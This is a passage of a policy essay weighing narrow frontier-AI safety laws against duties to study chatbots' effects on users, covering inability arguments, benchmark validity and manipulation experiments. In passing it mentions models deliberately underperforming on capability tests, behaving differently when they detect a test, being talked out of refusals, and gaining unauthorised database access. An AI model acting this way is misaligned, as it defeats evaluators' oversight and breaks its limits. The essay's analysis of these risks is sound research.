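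### The evidence dilemma

Supporters of narrow laws also have to explain why the state should act on severe risks before the evidence is conclusive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly. An early law may entrench measures that don't work, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had made the same point, and the California State Assembly quoted it in an analysis of SB 53. The review added that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce a risk.

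SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, disclose evidence that public bodies can check. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Wiener called it a transparency law that is "not mandating what they have to do" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). If such a law turns out to be badly aimed, the state has lost relatively little. Carnegie also points out that some of the risks are no longer hypothetical, because models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

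This is a good reason to start with disclosure and with the risks for which delay would do the most harm, but a weaker reason to stop there. Policymakers face the same dilemma over effects on users, and SB 53 produces almost no evidence about those. After five years of the law, California could know a great deal about how companies test whether their models help with cyberattacks, and no more than it does today about dependence on chatbots. Anyone who then argued for leaving dependence out of the law because the evidence was thin would be citing a gap that the law had partly caused.

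### Harms that need an ability the model lacks

Frontier-safety researchers have a more technical argument for testing capabilities. If a harm requires a certain capability and a model lacks that capability, the model cannot cause that harm in any product, for any user, in any country. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument. It is one way to build a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting.

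A sound demonstration that a model lacks a dangerous capability applies in every setting, including those nobody has thought of, while the result of a user study may not hold for another product or group of people. This breadth is a large advantage when testing a general-purpose model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might divide the claim "not capable enough to cause serious harm" into a set of red lines and give evidence that the model is below each one.

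Clymer and colleagues set out what the argument requires:

1. A red team lists the strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team designs simpler "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the tasks even after the team has fine-tuned it to do them.

The conclusion also depends on three assumptions. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must not gain the ability later through learning or modification. And the red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and models it imitates.

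The assumption about elicitation, the researchers' term for bringing out a model's abilities, is the hardest to justify. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and techniques. But an argument that a model can't do something dangerous needs an upper bound. Testers can also miss an ability by chance. If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each independent attempt, testers who give it 100 attempts have a 37% chance of seeing no success, while attackers who can try thousands of times will almost certainly see one. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which OpenAI lists as a subject for further research.

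Outside testers are often in a worse position than the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these testers often have only days to work and can only send the model questions and read its answers. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who can only question the model cannot fine-tune it, so they cannot check the third step themselves.

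Developers can also confuse inability with unwillingness. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an inability claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it with training that makes the model refuse forbidden requests. But this training only gives the model a tendency to refuse. Users can sometimes talk the model out of refusing, and further training can remove the tendency.

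The argument also stops holding as models improve. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. In August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in its Astra model. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and added isolation and monitoring. Once a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, safety depends on its safeguards, who has access and what the product allows the model to do, all of which vary with the setting.

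OpenAI's own June blueprint reflects this. It calls for risk assessments fitted to the context in which a model is deployed, and for government evaluations that cover safeguards as well as capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Wiener. He said the bill set standards according to a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk environment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

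Developers cannot rule out some harms, such as those from flattery or dependence, by showing that a model is incapable of causing them. Any chatbot good enough to be useful can agree with its user, praise bad ideas and keep a lonely person talking, so a test of whether it *can* do these things would give the same result for every useful model. The developer would have to find out how often the model does them and what happens to its users. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contrasts safety cases for frontier AI, which concentrate on catastrophic misalignment and weapons-related abilities, with ordinary safety engineering, where a hazard is anything that could cause physical harm, environmental harm or, increasingly, some kinds of psychological harm.

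### Whether capability tests are firm enough to enforce

A regulator must be able to show that a company failed in its duty. Capability tests suit this because another tester can give the same model the same tasks and compare the scores. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) concludes from OpenAI's experience with government cyber testing that companies need a "consistent and repeatable" process. Studies of users are slower and more expensive. A trial that could detect the rise in depression would have to follow a very large group for a year, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then.

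The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, said in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint that self-improvement, loss of control and even cyber and weapons capabilities "lack agreed evaluation methods". OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later with the companies it measures, and the blueprint does not define "severe risk". Bommasani and colleagues also refer to the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Two laboratories may get the same score from the same test and still disagree about whether that score indicates danger. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" based on automated tests, expert opinion and doubts about the methods.

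The state laws avoid this difficulty because they hold a company to its own published plan, so the state doesn't need to know whether a promised evaluation was good. The same approach would work for user studies if the laws counted them as part of the plan. Newsom signed two further laws in September 2026, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. According to Xinhua, the audits they cover assess the controls and processes companies need to comply with state law, so they will not by themselves produce an agreed test.

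### What other laws already cover

Wiener and Bores both rely on separate laws to address other harms. Bores told TechSpective (2025) that the RAISE Act is "not about algorithmic bias or discrimination" because separate bills deal with those. OpenAI also supports a separate Californian bill, SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots. It is reasonable to spread duties across several acts, but this protects users of general-purpose chatbots only to the extent that the other laws cover those chatbots.

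| Law | Does it apply to a general-purpose chatbot? | From when | Must anyone examine effects on users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Yes | February 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Only if the provider intends it for a listed use, such as recruitment | December 2027; August 2028 in regulated products | In part, for fundamental rights |
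| EU Digital Services Act, duties of the largest services | Only if it, or a part such as its search function, counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it | Four months after designation | Yes, each year |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, as software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | No; it provides compensation after an injury |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Probably, if it can keep up a relationship over several conversations | January 2026 | No; operators need a protocol on suicide and self-harm |
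| California SB 1119, on companion chatbots | Possibly, where minors use it as a companion | Awaiting the governor's decision in early September 2026 | Yes, through risk assessments and audits, for minors |

The European high-risk rules, for example, will cover a system that an employer buys to screen job applicants. But if a manager pastes the same applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot's provider can reply that it never intended that use. The Californian laws apply to conversation itself, but they deal mainly with suicide and with children, so they largely leave out an adult who slowly becomes more isolated.

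Product liability has the widest coverage in principle, because it does not depend on a list of uses. The European directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. But a claimant must connect the product with their own injury, which is very difficult when the harm is visible only as a higher rate of injury across many users. In the depression example, 5.25 million of the 50 million users have symptoms, and the chatbot caused 250,000 of those cases. If nothing else distinguishes the claimants, the probability that the chatbot caused any one person's symptoms is about 5%. American civil courts generally require causation to be more likely than not, so nearly all of these claims would fail, even though the total harm is large. The European directive lets courts presume a causal link in some technically difficult cases, but a claimant must still show that the link is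 likely. OpenAI says that liability law should preserve accountability for severe harms and give developers no blanket exemption, which would help people with a clear individual injury but do little for the users in this example.

The division of labour therefore works fairly well for some harms, such as discrimination by specialised hiring software, and will work better once the European rules apply. But it mostly leaves nobody responsible for addressing gradual effects on adults. The same is largely true of effects on employment or public knowledge, except where a service falls under the Digital Services Act, which covers effects on public debate and elections.

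### Attention, cost and box-ticking

Bores also has a practical objection to broad legislation. He told Tech Brew that a single comprehensive AI bill would be like having "one economy bill", and that putting everything into one controversial measure could mean missing many of the issues. In July 2026 Lehane warned of "policy creep", meaning that extra provisions and differing state rules would take developers' resources away from safety, especially at small companies. OpenAI similarly says it set a high bar in its own framework to make sure the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity.

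If a broad duty required developers to assess twenty kinds of social effect before each release, the easiest way to comply would be to write a few paragraphs on each, based on published research. The Commission's small evaluation unit would then have to read weak sections on subjects such as loneliness, which would leave it less time for cyber evaluations.

Narrow duties are expensive too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tighter security for evaluating and training its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that competitors might struggle to pay for the same measures if California required them. Those costs come from safeguards more than from tests, but they give OpenAI a commercial reason to prefer legal duties that it already largely meets. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory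 national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's preference for a narrow law is therefore weak evidence that a narrow law is best, though its commercial interests don't make its argument wrong.

Neither Bores nor OpenAI offers evidence that studying users would reduce the quality of tests for dangerous capabilities. The two kinds of work need different people, since a psychologist who runs chatbot trials would not otherwise test a model's knowledge of virology. But the two do compete for managers' attention, time before a release and the regulator's staff. A narrow law can also lead to box-ticking, as SB 53 covers only one category of risk and still lets a company choose undemanding tests. A legislature worried about dilution could require one or two well-specified studies instead of a general duty to consider society, and could limit them to the most widely used products. Bommasani and colleagues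 mention the number of users as one possible threshold for legal duties of this kind.

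## The case for testing effects on users and on society

The narrow laws don't require anyone to find out how frontier models affect their users, though other rules may. Many AI ethics researchers consider this a mistake in method as well as priorities. They argue that harm depends so heavily on where and how people use a model that testing the model alone often examines the wrong thing.

### The framing trap

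*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this error the "framing trap." The paper is about computer scientists' efforts to build fair software for making predictions about people. A developer falls into the trap by judging one component against a social standard, such as fairness, while ignoring the rest of the system that produces the outcome.

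The main example is bail. In many American courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing, and a judge sees the score before deciding whether to release the person. The developer may guarantee that any racial disparity in the scores stays below a set level. But some judges defer to the scores, some ignore them, and some depart from them more often for one group than for another.

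Suppose the software recommends detaining 200 of 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants. A test of the software would correctly find no disparity. But if judges follow those recommendations and also detain 10% of the Black defendants and 2% of the white defendants whom the software would release, the courts detain 280 Black defendants and 216 white defendants. The test result therefore can't guarantee that the courts treat the two groups equally.

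A tool may also change how the people around it behave, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect. Judges may come to trust the scores because they look rigorous, or may resent a private company's influence on their work. Their habits after a year may differ from those of the first month, so a single early study of them could mislead too.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that answers medical questions. The patient takes the place of the judge, and may leave out a symptom, misread the answer or ignore it. The accuracy of the answers is only one factor in whether patients get suitable care.

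### "AI safety is not a model property"

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about the misuse of general-purpose models. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which may warn of an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never receives. A model that refused all such requests would also have to refuse to write ordinary business emails. Whether the email does any damage depends largely on defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

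They make a similar point about disinformation. According to research they cite, true but misleading social media posts increased reluctance to be vaccinated about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately.

The essay is more moderate than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any setting, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. They also exclude from their argument people's reliance on faulty medical or legal advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, takes a position not far from theirs. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product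 or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them.

Part of the argument is weaker now than it was in early 2024, when people mostly used models to answer one request at a time. A model working as an agent may now choose the target, write the email and prepare the attachment, so it has much more of the context. It is also important to know if a model can break into well-defended computer systems without help, whatever the setting. OpenAI could not rule this out for its Astra model in August 2026.

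Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for such cases, because they wanted red teams to warn early of new offensive abilities so that others could prepare. Their essay is a good argument against treating a passed model test as proof of safety, but not against capability tests, and it doesn't by itself establish that developers should study their users.

### Laws that rely on tests before release

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) applies the framing trap to legislation. Regulators developed many of their methods for software with a single task, such as screening job applicants. A tester can compare such software's predictions with known outcomes, test only its intended use, and expect other testers to get the same result.

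General-purpose models have no single task, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often poor predictors of performance in a particular job. Companies that build products on a model then change its behaviour through further training and instructions. A law that applies to a model regardless of its use can refer only to what all its uses share, mostly technical features such as the amount of computation. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

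Wang and colleagues give the example of California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". They argue that such an assessment leaves out users, product design and the procedures of the organisations that adopt the model. A law based on this assessment may therefore misjudge where harm arises.

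Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He objected that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, while smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

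The veto offers only limited support for studying users, though. Newsom mainly objected to burdens on harmless uses and to the effect on innovation, and he did not ask developers to measure effects on people. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models based on the computation used to train them.

Wang and colleagues would rather regulate applications and their consequences than the technology itself. They accept rules on the technology if three conditions hold: rules about uses would be impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs. Like supporters of the narrow laws, they think catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, can justify such rules because a remedy afterward may come too late.

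Their reasoning also makes it harder to justify adding user studies to a model developer's duties. If the effects depend on the application, the company that builds the application may be better placed to study them. This is much less of a problem for the most popular chatbots, because the same company usually develops the model and runs the product. It designs the interface, holds the conversation records and can run a trial on the finished service.

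### What developers study and report

Critics also doubt that companies will study these effects voluntarily. The DeepMind researchers counted published evaluations in 2023 and found that most covered only the capability layer. Two later studies looked at what companies research and disclose.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the team classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Within this group, the companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing before release, while it was mainly universities that studied ethics and bias.

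The team also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, such as "hospital", "misinformation", "persuasion" and "hallucinations". After splitting credit for papers with authors from several institutions, they found 67 matches among 1,527 corporate papers, about 4%. Only six of the corporate papers dealt with behavioural topics such as persuasion and flattery. No paper in this group, from companies or universities, was about addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

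The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those about making models faster or more accurate, so it does not measure how much of their safety research covered these subjects. The keyword search also misses papers that use other words, such as "loneliness", and the sample excludes system cards, the reports in which companies describe their tests of a new model. But some of the matching papers had little to do with safety. For instance, only 18% of those on finance also counted as safety research.

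Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect to commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk. But the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Academics have little access to data on how people use commercial systems, which probably limits what they can study.

A count of papers also doesn't measure harm. A subject may attract few papers because the harm is rare, because nobody has the data, or because companies keep their results private. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers. The lawsuits are a good reason to investigate, but they don't establish how often such harm occurs. The count supports the claim that few researchers study these effects, but a legislator would need other evidence that the effects are serious.

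Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on how well they reported evaluations of seven kinds of social impact. For each kind, a source received 0 if it reported no evaluation and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

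Reporting on environmental impact fell especially sharply, from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting also declined, although its average recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter studied. Meta, for example, described its bias evaluations in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Only 8% of the developers' reports included any information about the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

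The gap between developers and outsiders partly results from how Reuel and colleagues built their samples. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, but gave a developer's report a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. The fall in environmental reporting is harder to attribute to sampling, because it appears when developers' reports are compared with earlier ones of the same kind.

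Interviews with ten people from commercial and non-profit developers suggest why some effects go untested or unreported. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Others mentioned a lack of staff and of good methods. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but the difference between them matters for legislation. Developers reported on their environmental impact in 2022, so a legal duty could probably make them do so again. It would do less for subjects such as privacy, where Reuel and colleagues say reliable methods are lacking.

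### The dispute over the Code's list of risks

The EU could have used the Code of Practice to make some of this work compulsory. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 people in companies, universities and civil society. The chairs and vice-chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anka Reuel, a lead author of the study of developers' reports.

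The early drafts of the Code separated the risks that every developer had to assess from a list of "additional" ones. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that the third draft, of March 2025, made the additional risks "optional" and moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one. The optional list also included risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Only the four risks in the final Code remained compulsory.

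The drafters' main reason was legal. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and they thought many threats to fundamental rights did not meet that condition. They also wrote that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Concern about regulatory burden also played a part. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set out the principle that measures should not impose an excessive burden. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a workshop participant spoke of easing the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

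Civil society groups protested in *Civil society's urgent warning* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner. The Act's lead negotiators also wrote to her. Both letters argued that a risk can become systemic simply because very many people use a model, even if older models carry the same risk.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered the drafters in more detail. On the legal point, it cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If this holds for frontier models, at least one form of discrimination grows with capability, so it might meet the Act's condition.

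On the other laws, the organisation identified a problem for companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model. The Act requires them to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. A company that builds a recruitment tool may be unable to remove a bias that comes from the model. The draft did not require the model's developer to tell that company how the developer had checked its data for bias.

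Not every critic wanted a longer compulsory list. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, commented on the draft in *EU AI Act*. It called the selected risks a "fundamental issue" because they would exclude smaller developers and researchers. Adding discrimination and privacy to the list would have satisfied the rights groups but increased the work for these smaller developers.

The final Code kept the four risks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call the result a compromise, since developers must still consider fundamental rights when they list possible risks. They also see a "fundamental rights gap", because it is uncertain whether developers or the AI Office will give these risks further attention in practice.

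Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading of the Act, but they conclude that its wording favours a narrower one, under which a risk qualifies as systemic if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. The drafters' legal argument is therefore stronger than their critics allowed, and the legislature would have to amend the Act to remove the obstacle completely. Hacker and colleagues suggest defining systemic risk by the harm and deciding separately which developers should have duties. They also point out that, under the present definition, an older model can stop posing a "systemic" risk when a better one appears, even if people use the older model exactly as before.

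One of the risks on the optional list soon led to the scandal over Grok's sexual images. Hacker and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of harm from combining a model with a large platform. The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act supports the drafters' claim that other laws can address such risks, but the investigation began only after the images had spread.

### Who chooses the risks

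The dispute was also about who gets to decide which harms are worth testing for. Under the American state laws, companies largely decide for themselves, while in Europe the Code's drafters and the developers share the decision.

Selbst and colleagues warned about this kind of arrangement in their work on fairness. The people who define a problem also influence what counts as solving it, and those subject to a technology often have "little voice at all". Researchers who listen mainly to groups they already know can become "accidental kingmakers". In the last round of work on the Code, the AI Office offered dedicated workshops to developers and representatives of national governments. The chairs planned more for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission (2025).

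Developers also have reasons to avoid some questions. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company that tries hard to build an attack with its own model may discover a danger it cannot remove. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks. They therefore want outsiders to lead this testing, but warn that outsiders have priorities of their own. Until about 2024, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks.

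Reuel and colleagues want affected communities to help design evaluations, because researchers may otherwise base the tests on their own assumptions. For example, a bias test that includes only men and women will miss harm to non-binary people. One interviewee from a non-profit developer asked for ways for people without technical training to turn their experiences into evidence. Content moderators could describe working conditions that no benchmark covers, and job applicants could explain which errors harm them most.

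Participants in the consultation, however, had no vote on the final list. The Code's drafters received 427 submissions to their first consultation and more than 300 on each of the first two drafts, and some participants still felt that they had lost the argument. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four working groups, complained that the third draft moved further away from protecting fundamental rights.

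People also cannot report an effect they are unable to notice, such as the chatbot's slight effect on depression in the earlier example. Users could help decide whether to study mental health and which experiences a questionnaire should cover, but researchers would still need a large controlled study to measure the effect.

### Endless settings and unforeseen uses

Opponents of a wider duty can reply that the setting in which a general-purpose model is used has no natural boundary. A study of patients could lead to a study of their doctors, then of the hospital, then of the health system. Selbst and colleagues admit that designers cannot allow for every social circumstance, and that including everything would destroy the benefits of a simplified test. They recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and stating clearly what it includes. For bail software,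 that could mean testing the score together with the judge's decision.

This makes the task finite, but someone still has to choose which uses to test. A trial with patients would reveal little about recruiters who use the same model to rank applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues consider the framing trap largely unavoidable for anyone who evaluates a general-purpose model on its own. A law could name a few uses, chosen by how many people they affect and how serious a mistake would be, but it would still miss harms in other uses.

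Developers can also object that they cannot foresee what other people will do with their models. Wang and colleagues take this objection seriously because the law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. The objection is convincing for an unusual application that another firm builds after release, especially if that firm runs a downloaded copy that the developer cannot observe.

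The objection that a developer cannot predict every use of its model is much weaker for uses that are already common. A company whose chatbot has millions of users knows that some of them ask about their health or treat it as a companion, and it can check its records to see how many. It can study these uses without predicting all the others. Wang and colleagues add that the few companies at the top of the supply chain control the core technology and have great influence over the firms that depend on it, so they should not escape responsibility altogether. When another firm builds the product, the law could at least require the developer to share what it knows about the model's weaknesses. The builder of a recruitment tool would need that information to test for bias.

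## The case for making tests valid before making them mandatory

Suppose the law required developers to pass on their bias results, and a company building a recruitment tool received a model's score on BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias. One BBQ question tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that stereotypes men might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked models by their accuracy on BBQ and found that the order resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. The recruitment company might therefore learn more about how well the model reasons than about how it treats women. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that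 developers report for new commercial models.

Researchers who specialise in measurement see this as a general problem, and think a compulsory test at any layer is worth little until somebody has shown what it measures. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the concept its designers say it measures. It has external validity to the degree that its results hold outside the test. A set of sums might be a sound test of arithmetic but have little external validity if, for instance, the model makes more mistakes when the same sums appear in a messy invoice.

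### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a scheme that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word.
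2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea with things an evaluator can observe.
3. The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a scoring rule, a classifier or a set of instructions for annotators.
4. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, evaluators might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They would then use research on language to list patterns that demean people, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The measurement would be the number of these patterns in an output. Evaluators would build the instrument only after these steps, by deciding who should annotate the outputs and how to train those annotators.

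AI researchers often build a dataset to measure a concept without first defining the concept. Wallach and colleagues mention two popular benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which relied on crowdworkers who had no precise definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one, and they may have disagreed.

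Skipping the definition also shuts out people who could have improved it. Few people outside the field can comment on a scoring script, but someone with a disability could point out that the definition's list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Writing such definitions takes a lot of work. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues are studying whether AI tools can help draft them, and have designed a worksheet for checking the drafts (*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, 2026).

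Once an instrument exists, evaluators can look for several kinds of evidence that it is valid. Its results should agree with those of other tests of the same concept and differ from those of tests of other concepts. BBQ accuracy does poorly on both. The instrument should also cover the important parts of the definition and predict related events that it does not measure. Wallach and colleagues also consider the consequences of using it. If a company used a measure of demeaning text to block outputs, for example, members of the groups concerned might be unable to get help writing about their own experiences.

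### Harmful manipulation in four steps

The scheme is most useful for disputed concepts such as harmful manipulation, one of the Code of Practice's four specified risks. The background concept includes the different things people mean by "manipulation", which are lying, emotional pressure, exploiting someone's weaknesses, and influence that works only because its target does not notice it. It also includes their disagreements about cases such as a truthful health campaign that relies on fear.

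The European Commission's Code narrows the concept to strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It highlights multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

This is not yet a systematised concept, because it does not explain how an observer could tell distortion from ordinary persuasion. An evaluator could add a rule, for example that a conversation counts as manipulative if the model hides its goal from the user and uses at least one tactic from a fixed list, such as inventing a fact or exploiting a fear the user has mentioned. The manipulation would count as successful if the user's belief or decision moved towards the hidden goal.

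An evaluator might recruit 3,000 people, give each a small sum of real money to invest in one of two funds, and randomly divide them into three equal groups. The first group reads neutral information. The second discusses the choice with a model instructed to argue honestly for the riskier fund. The third talks to the same model, instructed to promote that fund by any means. Annotators mark the tactics used in each conversation without knowing which group it came from. Afterwards, the participants who talked to the model say what they think it was instructed to do.

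Suppose 220 people in the first group choose the riskier fund, 270 in the second and 300 in the third. The best estimate is that honest argument raises the share by 5 percentage points and that permission to manipulate adds another 3. But with groups of this size, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

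A persuasion score based on a single message is much cheaper. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, read one AI-written message and rate it again. If model A moves them by 6 points with accurate statistics and model B moves them by 3 points with an invented quotation, model A gets twice the score, although only model B deceived anyone. The score is relevant because persuasion is one of the means the Code lists, but it misses most of the rest.

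| Part of the Code's description | One-message score | Experiment with three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change in beliefs | Yes | Only if the evaluator also asks about beliefs |
| Change in behaviour | No | Yes, through the choice of fund |
| Deception as distinct from honest persuasion | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns | No | Yes |
| Influence that people do not detect | No | Yes, through the questions afterwards |
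| Personalised targeting | No | Partly, if participants tell the model about themselves |
| Large populations or important decision-makers | No | No, this needs separate modelling |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes much closer to the legal concept than a one-message score does. It measures the manipulative cues in a model's behaviour ("propensity") separately from changes in what participants believe and do ("efficacy"). The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, took place in the United States, Britain and India, and gave participants' decisions real stakes. They expand on tests that Google reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model, so a frontier developer can already run studies of this kind.

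A good experiment on one task may still be weak evidence about another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that manipulated most on one task did not reliably do so on others, so a developer that tested only investment advice would have to explain why the result should apply to elections. The paper also found that the highest rates of manipulation occurred only when instructions explicitly permitted it, which is not typical of real products.

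### What the Code means by rigour

The Code's glossary suggests ways to meet the three standards in Appendix 3.1. Developers can support internal validity with large samples, for instance, or by keeping test questions out of the training data. They can support external validity, which in the Code concerns only the model's own behaviour outside the test environment, by documenting how that environment differs from the real world and how varied it is. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so other people can check them.

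The three standards do not include construct validity. A one-message study with 10,000 participants could produce the same result every time and accurately predict how persuasive the model's messages would be on a public website. It would then arguably meet all three standards without showing whether the model manipulates people.

The AI Office could still object to such a study by arguing that a persuasion score is not an appropriate method for assessing manipulation, since Measure 3.2 requires methods that are appropriate for the risk. But the Code does not expressly require developers to document how they chose what to measure for each risk. Such a record would make the mismatch easier to see. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, offers practical advice on the three listed standards, including for human uplift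 studies.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and the Code tells developers to minimise this risk.

Benchmark scores can also reduce a developer's duties. Under Appendix 2, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no other difference between the models that would increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk. A developer using a benchmark that measures the wrong thing could therefore skip a check that might have exposed the mistake. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but this does little to correct for a benchmark that measures a different concept.

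### What reviews of benchmarks have found

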